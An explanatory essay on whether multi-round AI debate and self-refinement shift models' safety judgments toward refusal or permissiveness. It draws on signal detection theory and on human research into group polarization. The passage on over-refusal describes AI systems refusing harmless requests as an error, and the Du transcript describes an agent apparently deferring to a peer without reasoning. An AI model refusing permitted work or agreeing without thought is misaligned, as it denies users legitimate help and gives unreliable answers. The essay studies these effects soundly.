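# Do multi-round AI deliberations drift toward excessive caution or excessive permissiveness?

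## How AI agents deliberate over several rounds, and what would count as excessive drift

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. An agent is one running instance of a language model, so the participants may be copies of a single model or a mixture of different ones. In a related procedure, self-refinement, one model criticises and rewrites its own draft. Developers use both to get better answers from existing models. Some of those answers are judgments about danger, such as whether to help with a request, whether to take a gamble, or whether harm to one person is acceptable for the sake of others. The final judgment can differ from the first. If such changes tended toward refusing and warning, or toward complying and approving, adding rounds would alter how safe or useful a system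 is without anyone having chosen that. Psychologists call the gap between a group's decision and the average of its members' earlier individual decisions a choice shift, and they once thought that groups shifted toward riskier decisions.

### From first answers to a verdict

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the debate procedure that much later work copies. Each agent first answers the question alone. The program that runs the debate then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. Each such pass is a round, and the program repeats it a fixed number of times or until the agents agree. Most of the experiments used two rounds and three copies of the then-current ChatGPT.

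One of their transcripts shows the steps on an arithmetic problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Working alone, one agent guessed a total of 225 gems, and the other correctly calculated 595. After reading the second agent's work, the first accepted its count of rubies but made a new mistake about the emeralds and got 560. After one more exchange, it wrote that it agreed with the second agent and gave 595. That last message contains no new calculation, so we can't tell from the transcript whether the first agent had followed the argument or merely deferred.

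Each agent's first answer depends only on the question, and each later answer depends on the question and all agents' answers from the previous round. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes roughly this procedure, with a majority vote over the final answers as the output. Papers differ in how they count rounds. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, call the independent first answers round one, so their three-round debates contain only two exchanges.

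Designers choose whether each agent reads every other agent's responses or only a few, whether agents have different roles, and whether they are told to seek agreement or hold their ground. Du and colleagues found that prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. They described the models as relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of their training.

The group must also turn several opinions into one decision. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, finds three common ways to do this. A majority vote is simple and always produces a decision, at least with an odd number of agents and two options. Consensus requires that no agent object to the proposed answer. One holdout can stall it, so nearly all systems also cap the number of rounds. A judge, or arbiter, reads the exchange and decides alone. This always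 produces a decision, but the judge's biases, such as favoring whichever side it reads first, carry over into the group's decision.

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, use an arbiter to decide whether a chatbot's reply to a hostile request was harmful. A critic agent looks for violations and a defender agent offers more innocent readings. They debate five safety aspects that the system picks for each case, and stop when they place the reply in the same risk band or start repeating themselves. A judge agent, the arbiter, then reads the whole debate and scores the risk out of ten. In this kind of design, the verdict can shift even if neither debater has changed position, because the arbiter has its own threshold for calling a reply harmful.

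### One model criticising itself

Self-refinement needs only one agent. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which a model writes a draft, is prompted to give specific and actionable feedback on it, and is then prompted to rewrite the draft using that feedback. Earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ends after a set number of passes (at most four in the paper's experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal.

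The critic and the author are the same model, which limits what the loop can correct. On math problems, ChatGPT responded that everything looked good in 94% of cases, and scores hardly changed. On tasks with many visible faults, such as fitting up to thirty required concepts into a sentence, average scores across the study's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era models rose from 29.0 to 49.7 over three passes. The feedback prompt determines which faults the model looks for, so if it covers only possible harms, it pushes rewrites only toward caution.

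People adopt these procedures mainly because they are an easy way to improve accuracy. Neither requires retraining or access to a model's internals. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67% for a single agent to about 82%, and in some cases the agents reached the right answer after all of them had started with wrong ones. Copies of a model also tend to contradict one another on facts they are uncertain about, and debate often removes those facts from the answer. These procedures can also save money in safety work. Lin and colleagues got a small model, Qwen3-14B, to agree with human raters nearly as well as a single GPT-4o judge, at a little under half the cost.

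### Cautious about what?

Researchers have looked for drift in three kinds of judgment, and "cautious" and "permissive" mean something different in each.

In a risky choice, the cautious option is the one with the more certain outcome, and the permissive option is the gamble. For example, taking a guaranteed £50 over a 50% chance of £120 is cautious.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares the judgments that models reach alone on moral dilemmas with those they reach in groups of two or three. In each dilemma, the models judge whether an act that breaks a norm is acceptable. Some of the dilemmas are "personal", meaning that someone must directly harm one individual to benefit a larger number. The cautious judgment in these cases is that the harm is unacceptable, and the permissive judgment is to allow it.

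In a safety decision, a system either refuses, warns about or flags a request, or it complies and approves. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests.

The different senses of caution and permissiveness don't fit on one scale from timid to reckless, because a decision can be permissive in one sense and cautious in another. Suppose five people are trapped in a cave, and the only way to reach them is to flood a passage where a sixth person is sheltering. The flooding will certainly kill the sixth person and has only a half chance of freeing the five. Approving the rescue is permissive about harm. It is also a gamble, since either one person or all six will die, whereas doing nothing leads to exactly five deaths. But the rescue lowers the expected number of deaths from 5 to 3.5, so somebody who cares most about saving lives could reasonably call approving it the careful decision.

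People tend to treat inaction as caution, which causes part of the confusion. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, covers omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. A group of agents that moves toward doing nothing may therefore be favoring the option that attracts less blame, which could be the more dangerous one.

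Refusals raise the same problem. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) concerns how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Such messages usually express distress rather than ask for help with self-harm, and suicide-prevention practice stresses staying in contact. Declining to supply a method and declining to talk to the person are both refusals, but it would be odd to count the second as safe.

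So anyone who claims drift has to say which scale they measured it on. If groups approve more rescues that cause harm in one experiment and take more gambles in another, they aren't necessarily showing the same tendency.

### Separating judgment from readiness to refuse

Even on a single scale, a change in the refusal rate is ambiguous. A group that refuses more hazardous requests after discussion may have become better at spotting them, or it may refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by measuring how well the group tells hazardous requests from harmless ones separately from its overall tendency to refuse.

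The theory assumes that each request gives the system some amount of evidence of danger. Hazardous requests give more on average, but the two kinds overlap: some harmless questions look alarming and some dangerous ones look innocent. The system refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply this to language models by counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. Two numbers then describe the system:

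d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The first measure, d′, is the distance between the average hazardous request and the average harmless one. If d′ is zero, the system cannot tell hazardous requests from harmless ones. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point midway between the two averages. A system with a lower c refuses more readily.

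Signal detection terms can confuse newcomers. A "liberal" criterion makes "yes" responses more likely, so if "yes" means refusing, the liberal system is the cautious one. The meaning of a positive criterion value, c, also depends on which response counts as a hit. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) studies when models should act and counts correct action as the hit, so a positive c there means holding back. Some authors also leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, which reverses its sign, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

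The table compares three results that a debate might produce when a system's first answers refuse 80% of hazardous requests and 10% of harmless ones. The last column counts the wrong decisions in a test with 100 requests of each kind.

| Judgments | Hazardous refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 30 |
| After debate: better discrimination | 88% | 6% | 2.73 | 0.19 | 18 |
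| After debate: shift to caution | 90% | 25% | 1.96 | −0.30 | 35 |
| After debate: shift to permissiveness | 65% | 4% | 2.14 | 0.68 | 39 |

With refusal rates of 88% for hazardous requests and 6% for harmless ones, the system catches more hazards and turns away fewer innocent users than before. Its threshold has barely moved, while d′, its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, has risen. People hope for this result from a debate, and the increase in refusals of hazardous requests doesn't by itself make it a drift toward caution.

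With a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 25%, hits are higher still, but false alarms have more than doubled. Nearly all the change is in c, and d′ is slightly lower. An evaluator who had tested only hazardous requests would have ranked this as the best of the three outcomes.

If the system refuses 65% of hazardous requests and 4% of harmless ones, it lets through 15 more hazardous requests in every hundred than before, but distinguishes hazardous from harmless requests about as well. An evaluator who tested only harmless requests would have seen over-refusal fall from 10% to 4% and reported a success.

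The fall in d′ from 2.12 to 1.96 is too small to take very seriously, because with 100 requests of each kind the first estimate of d′ has a standard error of about 0.22. If the two sets of judgments came from separate samples, even the rise to 2.73 would be slightly less than two standard errors of the difference, while the move in c from 0.22 to −0.30 would be more than three. Small experiments are therefore more likely to detect a threshold shift than an equally interesting change in discrimination.

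The formulas also assume that the evidence follows normal curves of equal spread for hazardous and harmless requests. Stanislaw and Todorov note that one cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no answers alone, and that when it fails, d′ changes with the threshold even if the true overlap between the curves stays the same. This is a reason to treat d′ and c as a summary of the two rates and to report the rates alongside them.

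### How much caution is too much

A shift of threshold is not a fault in itself. Some systems start out too permissive, and a debate that made them stricter would be doing them good. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best threshold from the cost of each error and from how common the signals are. Put in terms of refusals, the system should refuse when the evidence is at least β times likelier to come from a hazardous request than from a harmless one, where

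β = (harmless requests ÷ hazardous requests) × (cost of refusing a harmless one ÷ cost of approving a hazardous one)

Under the equal-spread assumption, the best c is ln(β)/d′. If both kinds of request are equally common and both errors are equally bad, β is 1 and the best c is 0, so the system in the example starts slightly too permissive. If approving a hazardous request is four times as bad as refusing a safe one, the best c for a system with a d′ of 2.12 drops to about −0.65. By that standard, the debate that moved the threshold to −0.30 still left the system too permissive.

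The answer changes a good deal in real traffic, where hazardous requests are rarer. If only one request in a hundred is hazardous, and a hazardous approval still counts as four times as bad as a needless refusal, the best c is about 1.5, and even the permissive system in the table refuses too readily. Over 10,000 requests, the shift to caution stops ten hazardous approvals and turns away 1,485 more harmless users. The shift is worthwhile only if one hazardous approval is worse than about 149 needless refusals, which may well be true for advice on building a weapon but surely isn't for a rude limerick. Landy describes the same conflict for airport baggage screeners. Missing a bomb is a disaster, which favors a low threshold, but hardly any bags contain one, which favors a high threshold.

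A drift toward caution is excessive when it moves the threshold past the point justified by the severity of each kind of error and the frequencies involved, without improving discrimination enough to compensate. The same applies to a drift toward permissiveness. An experiment that doesn't specify how bad each kind of error is can establish the direction of a shift, but it can't show that the shift is excessive.

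### What a claim of drift needs

Measuring the effect of discussion requires comparing a debate's verdict with a baseline of independent answers from the same model, equal in number to those the debate generates and pooled by the same rule. A single answer is not enough because voting changes verdicts even without discussion. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time when asked alone, a majority of nine independent answers will refuse it about 73% of the time. For a request the model refuses 40% of the time, the majority's refusal rate falls to about 27%. A researcher who compared single answers with group verdicts could mistake this effect of voting for an effect of discussion.

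Early work on accuracy shows how much it matters to give the baseline as many answers as the debate. Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote over three answers, but three agents debating over two rounds generate at least six. Ferreira and colleagues matched the counts, comparing three agents that gave three answers each with a vote over nine independent answers. Across 23 small open models, debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 percentage points on tasks that left room for improvement. It had no advantage over the nine-answer vote, which did better on one set of commonsense questions. *Debate or Vote* (2025) likewise attributes most of debate's gains to voting. One exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), which used GPT-4o to infer unstated product attributes and found that debate beat a majority vote by 87.9% to 86.7% with ten model calls each. Discussion can evidently add to what voting achieves,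 but the gain is small enough that the effect of unequal sampling would hide it.

A stricter experiment also separates the effect of reading other agents' reasoning from the effect of being asked to think again, because the instruction to revise changes the prompt, and prompts move thresholds. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) for 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In all 13, c was lower when the prompt told the model to prioritise refusing than when it told the model to prioritise answering. More explicit wording also lowered c, and d′ hardly changed. The three leading proprietary models received only 28 to 30 requests per configuration, so the evidence is firmer for the ten open models. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) has a good design for isolating the influence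 of peers. One set of agents gets the revision prompt with the other agents' reasoning, a second gets the same prompt with no peer text, and a third gets reasoning about unrelated problems. The third set shows how much of any change comes from a longer and more cluttered prompt.

The test set needs both harmless and hazardous requests, for the reasons shown in the table, and it needs difficult examples of each. If a model refuses all 100 hazardous requests, z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, which gives a hit rate of 99.5%, but much of the estimate then comes from the correction. The researchers must also decide in advance what counts as a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and offers of a safe alternative as non-refusals. Under that coding, a debate that turned flat refusals into careful partial help would count as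 a drift toward permissiveness, although many people would say the group had become more sensible.

Experimenters should record every agent's answer at every round, including the answer it gives before reading the others' answers. Suppose five of nine agents refuse at first and all nine refuse at the end. The majority verdict is "refuse" both times, so a record of verdicts alone would not show that the share of agents refusing rose from 56% to 100%. If an arbiter decides, experimenters should also record the debaters' last positions, to show whether the group moved or the arbiter overruled it.

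Recording results after every round also helps show when a change happened and catch experimental errors. Ferreira and colleagues found that almost all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In one set of mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after that exchange, then stayed flat through three more. If threshold shifts follow the same pattern, an experiment that looks only at the last round will attribute a shift to prolonged deliberation when it happened as soon as the agents saw one another's answers. The same study also found an error that could be mistaken for drift. Long transcripts had exceeded the amount of text some models could take in, without warning, and correcting this brought debate from 1.8 points behind independent sampling to level with it.

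## Choice shift and group polarization in human groups

The belief that groups make riskier decisions than individuals began with a master's thesis, Stoner's (1961) *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Stoner asked male management students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to advise imaginary people facing risky decisions. The students answered alone, then discussed each case in a group and agreed on an answer. The groups' advice was riskier than the average of their members' individual answers. Psychologists had expected groups to settle near that average, because research from the 1920s and 1930s had suggested that people make more extreme judgments alone than together.

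### The rise and fall of the risky shift

Stoner used the Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire, twelve short stories in which somebody must choose between a safe course and a more attractive but uncertain one. In one story, Mr. A, an electrical engineer with a wife and child, has a secure job with modest pay and a decent pension. A small new company offers him more money and perhaps a share of the business, but it may not survive. The reader marks "the lowest probability that you would consider acceptable" for Mr. A to take the new job, choosing from 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 chances in 10 that the company will prove sound. The reader can also answer that he should stay where he is whatever the odds, which researchers usually score as 10.

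Lower numbers mean a greater willingness to take risks. Someone who marks 3 would let Mr. A leave even if the company had a 70% chance of failing, while someone who marks 9 would accept at most a 10% chance.

Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem repeated the experiment in 1962 with liberal arts undergraduates, because future managers might prize boldness more than other people do. They ran 14 groups of men and 14 of women. Both sexes shifted toward risk, while students who answered twice without any discussion did not. The shift was small, averaging less than one chance in ten per story. Members' private answers after the discussion had also moved, so they were not just conceding for the sake of agreement. Some of the men answered again two to six weeks later, and their advice was still riskier than at the start.

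Wallach, Kogan and Bem had thought that groups might settle near the average, to minimize the largest concession any member had to make, or become more cautious because members feared looking foolhardy. To explain why groups took more risk instead, they proposed diffusion of responsibility, in which a person who decides jointly with others feels less responsible for a bad outcome and so accepts worse odds. Groups also took more risk in their later studies of decisions involving real money or a risk of physical discomfort.

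The questionnaire contained evidence against a general shift toward risk. Groups tended to become more cautious after discussing one story, in which a couple who have begun to quarrel must decide whether to marry. Averaging over all twelve stories hid this, because most of them encourage risk-taking. In 1968, Stoner used a wider range of stories and found that groups moved toward whichever course people generally valued, risky or cautious.

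Diffusion of responsibility can't explain that pattern. If sharing the blame makes people bolder, it should make them bolder about marriage too. Much of the "general" shift toward risk came from the choice of stories in the questionnaire. If most of them had been about couples with doubts about marrying, the overall shift would have been toward caution.

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the pattern wasn't specific to risk. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, their participants were 140 male secondary-school students in France. The students rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans alone, discussed them in small groups until they agreed on a rating, and then rated them alone again. They began somewhat favorable to de Gaulle and unfavorable to Americans, and after the discussions both attitudes had moved further from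 neutral. Moscovici and Zavalloni called this group polarization.

Moscovici and Zavalloni also thought that people had to care about the subject for a group to polarize. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people matched lines by length, which hardly anyone feels strongly about. A reference article from EBSCO suggests that this difference explains why the earlier work found conformity and Moscovici and Zavalloni found polarization.

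Chicago Booth's *Polarization* reports that hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries have since found the effect. Polarization is therefore easy to produce, but the number of studies doesn't measure how large the shift usually is or how many groups don't show it.

### Polarization, convergence and splitting

People use the word "polarization" for several different changes. Suppose five people rate a proposal from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favor), with 5 as neutral. They begin at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so their average is 6 and the group leans slightly in favor. The table shows four ways discussion might change their opinions.

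| Change | Ratings after discussion | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group polarization only | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Convergence only | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Polarization with convergence | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Split into two camps | 2, 3, 6, 9, 10 | 6 | 8 |

In social psychology, "polarization" refers to a shift in a group's average, whereas a newspaper would probably use the word only for a split. *Group Influence*, a page on psychologist David Myers's research, describes group polarization as the tendency of group interaction to amplify existing inclinations. By that definition, a group whose members all end at 7 has polarized even though they all agree.

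Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, measure homogenization, a fall in the spread of opinions, separately from polarization, a movement of the average toward the nearer end of the scale. Other researchers measure polarization by the spread itself, so a group that converged on a more extreme position would count as having depolarized. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, cite one paper that lists nine definitions of polarization, and a review of eighty studies of deliberation that divide about evenly between increases and decreases in it. Some of that disagreement must come from the differing definitions.

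Whether a population splits depends a lot on who talks to whom. The experiments in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* put 455 undergraduates into groups containing two similar-sized factions on opposite sides of an issue. The factions moved strongly toward each other. The groups also polarized, meaning that their average moved further in the direction it already leaned, but this shift was much smaller than the convergence. If the factions had met separately, each might have become more extreme instead.

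### A shift with nobody persuaded

Choice shift concerns the group's decision, which can differ from the members' average opinion even without discussion. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* separates aggregation, the direct effect of the decision procedure, from communication between members. Suppose five people are advising Mr. A, and the lowest odds of success they would accept are 3, 3, 3, 7 and 9 chances in 10. Their average is 5, but under majority rule the group's answer is 3, which is the riskier choice on this questionnaire. The group has shifted toward risk by 2 chances in 10 without any member changing their opinion.

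The same rule can produce the opposite shift. Members at 1, 3, 7, 7 and 7 also average 5, but the majority answer is 7, a shift toward caution. The larger cluster determines the decision under majority rule, no matter how far away the minority is.

A veto has a more consistent effect than majority rule. Suppose Mr. A may take the job only if every adviser finds the odds acceptable. The five people at 3, 3, 3, 7 and 9 would then require odds of 9 in 10, because the most demanding member decides. That is four chances in ten more cautious than their average of 5, although majority rule produced a risky shift from the same opinions. Requiring unanimous consent before acting makes a group more cautious, provided that it does nothing when it can't agree.

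Decision rules can't fully explain the early findings, because members' private answers also shifted. But they could explain part of any shift in the group's verdict. That part is less likely to last, because it disappears when the rule changes, whereas members who changed their opinions will carry the new ones into their next decision.

### Juries and political discussions

Advice to an imaginary engineer has no real consequences for the adviser, so later researchers studied decisions closer to those that real groups make. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 jury-eligible people. The juries considered punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant rather than to compensate the victim. The researchers measured each juror's view before deliberation and compared it with the jury's verdict.

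When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, a result similar to Moscovici and Zavalloni's. When jurors chose dollar amounts, the verdicts were systematically higher than the median of the jurors' individual judgments. Sunstein and his coauthors call this a severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that makes arguments for a higher award more persuasive in a jury room than arguments for a lower one.

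Part of the severity shift could have come from how it was measured. Dollar awards have no upper limit, and a few jurors name enormous sums. If six jurors favor awards of $0, $100,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $3 million, their median is $150,000 but their average is $650,000. A jury that awarded the average would appear to have become much more severe. This can't be the full explanation, however, because in 27% of the juries the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favored beforehand, which no kind of averaging produces.

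The dollar awards are the best evidence in this literature that discussion can shift groups in the same direction regardless of where they start. But this pattern depended on the scale used, since severity ratings moved in both directions.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The participants came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, and met in groups with others from their own city. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more alike, even when people gave them anonymously, so they weren't only conforming in public.

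Three of the four changes therefore happened together. Each side polarized in the psychologists' sense, members of each group converged, and the population of the two cities moved further apart. The study had only 63 participants, so it is limited evidence of how large these effects would be elsewhere, and the participants had been sorted by political leaning before they began talking.

### Why deliberative polls often fail to polarize

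In a deliberative poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organizers recruit and survey a broadly representative sample of the public. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments on each side, join randomly assigned small groups with moderators, and question a panel of experts. The organizers then survey them again. The groups don't have to reach a verdict.

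Luskin and colleagues examined 21 of these polls, covering 2,601 combinations of group and issue. The average opinion did not usually move toward the nearer end of the scale, as it would if groups generally amplified their initial leanings. They found no routine or strong polarization, and the faint tendency they did find was toward moderation. They also found only slight convergence. This is the most direct evidence against treating group polarization as a law of all discussion, because the study uses the psychologists' definition and covers many topics.

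Goyal and colleagues analyzed two online polls run with Meta, one about rules for virtual worlds, with 6,342 people, and another about generative AI, with 1,529. Control group members took each poll's two surveys without reading the materials or discussing anything. Their answers consistently became more alike on the second survey. Among those who deliberated, the spread of answers grew on some questions and shrank on others. Without the control groups, a researcher could have attributed to discussion a convergence that came from being surveyed twice.

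Goyal and colleagues also tested whether people kept their places relative to one another. They used Kendall's τ, a measure of how far two rankings agree, which equals 1 if the order of participants from most to least in favor is the same before and after the discussion. It was lower among those who deliberated than in the control group on 97% of questions in the first poll and 93% in the second. Discussion therefore changed the order of people's opinions, which would not happen if it only pushed everyone equally toward one end or squeezed them toward the middle. Goyal and colleagues read this as a sign that participants reconsidered their views. The result is suggestive, but people who became confused and answered more erratically would also change places. And because the spread of opinions was measured across all participants at once, it could have grown even while opinions inside each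 room converged.

Group composition is the obvious explanation for the contrast with Colorado. A group of Boulder liberals contains few people who will argue the conservative side, while a randomly assigned group usually includes some. But composition doesn't explain the contrast with the early laboratory work. Stoner's groups shifted even though he didn't sort students by their taste for risk. A random group from a population that mostly favors some policy will mostly favor it too, so random groups usually start with a lean that discussion could amplify.

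Unfamiliarity doesn't explain much either. Newly formed groups with unfamiliar tasks tend to polarize more than established groups working on familiar problems. Deliberative polls bring strangers together to discuss policies that many have barely thought about, so by this reasoning they should polarize more than most groups.

Procedure looks like a better explanation. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä tested it in Finland by giving like-minded groups the structure of a deliberative poll. They identified people with permissive or restrictive views on immigration, then randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. People with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even in like-minded groups. Neither the risky shift nor group polarization would predict this movement against the group's initial lean. However, participants may have felt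 pressure to sound tolerant because they were in a university's experiment.

Another Finnish experiment varied the discussion procedure. It placed 187 Finnish speakers in like-minded groups to discuss the status of Swedish, an official language in Finland and a long-standing source of argument. Some groups had a facilitator and rules for deliberation, and the rest had neither. The groups without them tended to polarize, while rules and facilitation reduced polarization and prevented extreme opinions from developing. Both sets of groups had the same kind of members and the same topic, so the procedure most likely caused the difference. The experiment was small, averaging fewer than 50 people per combination of opinion and procedure, and it can't separate the facilitator's effect from that of the rules.

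The need to reach a verdict might also matter, because a group looking for an answer has reason to pressure its dissenters. Stoner's students, the French schoolboys and the mock jurors all had to agree on an answer, whereas participants in a deliberative poll fill in a private questionnaire. But *Deliberation and Polarization* describes an experiment in which groups did have to decide how 216 people would divide real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. The experimenters varied whether groups were like-minded and whether they decided by unanimity or by taking the median proposal. Deliberation still moderated the groups, consistently moving their allocations toward standards of fairness. Dividing money may be a special case, since an even split is an obvious answer that people on either side can defend, and Mr. A's dilemma has no similar answer.

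Luskin and colleagues suggest that some people hold more extreme opinions than they would on reflection, because they hear mainly from people who agree with them, while others are near the middle because they have never paid the issue much attention. Careful discussion should move the first group toward the middle and let the second move away from it. On this view, whether opinions move toward or away from neutral doesn't by itself show whether discussion improved or distorted them. This would also explain why a large collection of polls shows little average movement, since the two effects would partly cancel. The account is hard to test on any particular issue because nobody can observe the opinion a person would hold after unlimited reflection.

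Procedure is the explanation with the best experimental support. Free discussion among people who lean the same way tends to strengthen that lean, but balanced information, a moderator and rules for hearing people out can weaken or reverse the tendency. Researchers separately disagree about why free discussion has this effect, mainly over whether to emphasize the arguments group members hear or what group members learn about one another's positions.

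### The direction that human groups would predict

If groups of AI agents behaved like human groups, the direction of a shift would depend on where the group started. Deliberation would strengthen a group's initial leaning, whether toward refusing a request or granting it, so shifts in both directions could occur in the same experiment. In the earlier example, where a system's first answers refuse 80% of hazardous requests and 10% of harmless ones, deliberation would tend to raise the first figure and lower the second. That would look like better discrimination between the two kinds of request rather than a drift toward caution or permissiveness. But it would also reinforce the system's mistakes, because a hazardous request that most agents took for an innocent one would become even more likely to be granted.

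An overall average could still move one way if most of the test cases started on the same side, as most of the stories in the Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire did. To test the prediction, researchers therefore need to look at each case separately and establish its lean before discussion. For a yes-or-no judgment, the lean depends on whether more or fewer than half of the independent answers are yes. The odds scale has no such natural midpoint, since accepting 5 chances in 10 may be timid advice about a chess move but reckless advice about heart surgery. Inferring a group's lean from its later shift would be circular.

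The severity shift in dollar awards leaves open the possibility that discussion will drift in one direction when one side's arguments are reliably more persuasive. Otherwise, the evidence from human groups gives no reason to expect discussion to favor either caution or permissiveness.

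## Persuasive arguments and social comparison as explanations

People in a discussion learn one another's reasons and positions. In the 1970s, the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive-arguments theory, according to which groups polarize because members hear new reasons. According to social-comparison theory, groups polarize because members learn one another's positions and adjust their own to compare favorably with the others. Ordinary conversation mixes reasons with positions, but they are easier to separate in a debate between language models, because the program that runs the debate controls what each agent reads.

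### How pooling arguments moves a group

In persuasive-arguments theory, every issue has a pool of arguments on each side. Each person knows only some of them, and their first opinion reflects the balance of the ones they know. During discussion, people share their arguments and learn new ones from each other. If most of the new arguments favor caution, the group becomes more cautious.

Suppose three people each know two arguments for caution that the others haven't thought of, and all three know the same argument for risk. When they share their arguments, the balance each person sees goes from two to one in favor of caution to six to one, so all three grow more cautious. If they had all started with the same three arguments, they would have learned nothing new from the discussion and their views would have stayed the same.

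To see how large the shift could be, suppose that each argument for caution doubles the odds that caution is right, each argument for risk halves them, and the arguments are independent. Starting from even odds, each member alone reaches 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. When they pool their arguments, the six for caution and one for risk bring the odds to 32 to 1, or 97%. If they had averaged their opinions instead, they would have stayed at 67%.

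Persuasive arguments theory can predict that discussion will reverse a group's initial leaning rather than strengthen it. Suppose all three members know the same two arguments for caution, and each also knows a different argument for risk. Each member starts with two arguments for caution and one for risk, but together they have three for risk and two for caution, so the group changes sides. For the group to polarize, the arguments that members don't share must favor the side they initially preferred. They usually will if each member's arguments are drawn at random from a pool that favors one side, but not if everyone has learned the same standard case for one side.

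An argument also has to be good enough to accept. *Novel argumentation and attitude change* (Vinokur and Burnstein, 1978) treated validity and novelty as separate properties of a persuasive message. An argument should therefore move only people who find it valid and haven't already considered it.

Several experiments support the idea that the pool of arguments is lopsided. *Ambiguity as a Mediator of Choice Shift Processes* (Hale, 1984) describes one in which Vinokur and Burnstein asked people to list arguments for both options in stories like that of Mr. A, the engineer considering a riskier job. The lists mostly favored risk for stories that usually make groups riskier, and caution for stories that usually make them more cautious. Ebbesen and Bowers counted the arguments that groups made while discussing twelve stories. The proportion favoring risk correlated at 0.83 with the size and direction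 of the shift, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

That correlation could have arisen because groups already moving toward risk voiced arguments to justify it. So Ebbesen and Bowers also played people recorded discussions in which 10% to 90% of the arguments favored risk. The higher the proportion, the more the listeners shifted toward risk. Silverthorne had people produce arguments for risk, for caution, or for both equally. Equal numbers produced hardly any shift, and arguments against the usual direction of a story's shift reversed the shift. These are the strongest results for the theory, because the experimenters controlled the balance of arguments and the same story could produce a shift either way.

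### A shift without bias in any member

People can leave a discussion with more extreme views without having reasoned badly, for example by ignoring the other side. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) simulates groups in which every agent reasons well. The agents share the same correct model of how the evidence bears on a claim, update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and never count a piece of evidence twice. Two agents with the same evidence therefore always hold the same belief, and agents disagree only because they have seen different evidence.

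At the start of each run, the program randomly sets which facts are true. Each agent discovers some of them, and the agents pass evidence to one another one piece at a time. To study polarization, Assaad and colleagues used a balanced set of possible facts, with three that would support the claim and three that would count equally strongly against it. They compared the average belief before any exchange with the average after 25 steps, over 800 runs. In most runs, the average moved further in the direction it already leaned. Groups ranged from 10 to 500 agents, and the shift was sharper in larger groups and weaker when agents could talk to only a few neighbors.

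This happens because most runs contain more evidence on one side, even though the design is balanced. If a claim is true, strong evidence for it is more likely to turn up than equally strong evidence against it. The agents' first samples reflect that imbalance, and the agents see more of it when they exchange evidence.

On questions of fact, then, a group can polarize because it is reasoning well. This may be what happens when a group of agents becomes surer that a dangerous request is dangerous. The explanation is harder to apply to moral dilemmas or matters of taste, where there may not be an underlying fact that makes arguments for one side more common. The simulation also shows that pooling evidence is enough to produce a shift, but not that people polarize for this reason.

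Assaad and colleagues also varied how the agents chose which evidence to share. When agents shared evidence at random, they eventually all had the same evidence and agreed. When each agent shared only the strongest evidence for its current view, weaker evidence stopped circulating, and groups with different beliefs could form and persist. This selection involved no dishonesty, and people with limited time often do the same.

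### Wanting to stand slightly ahead

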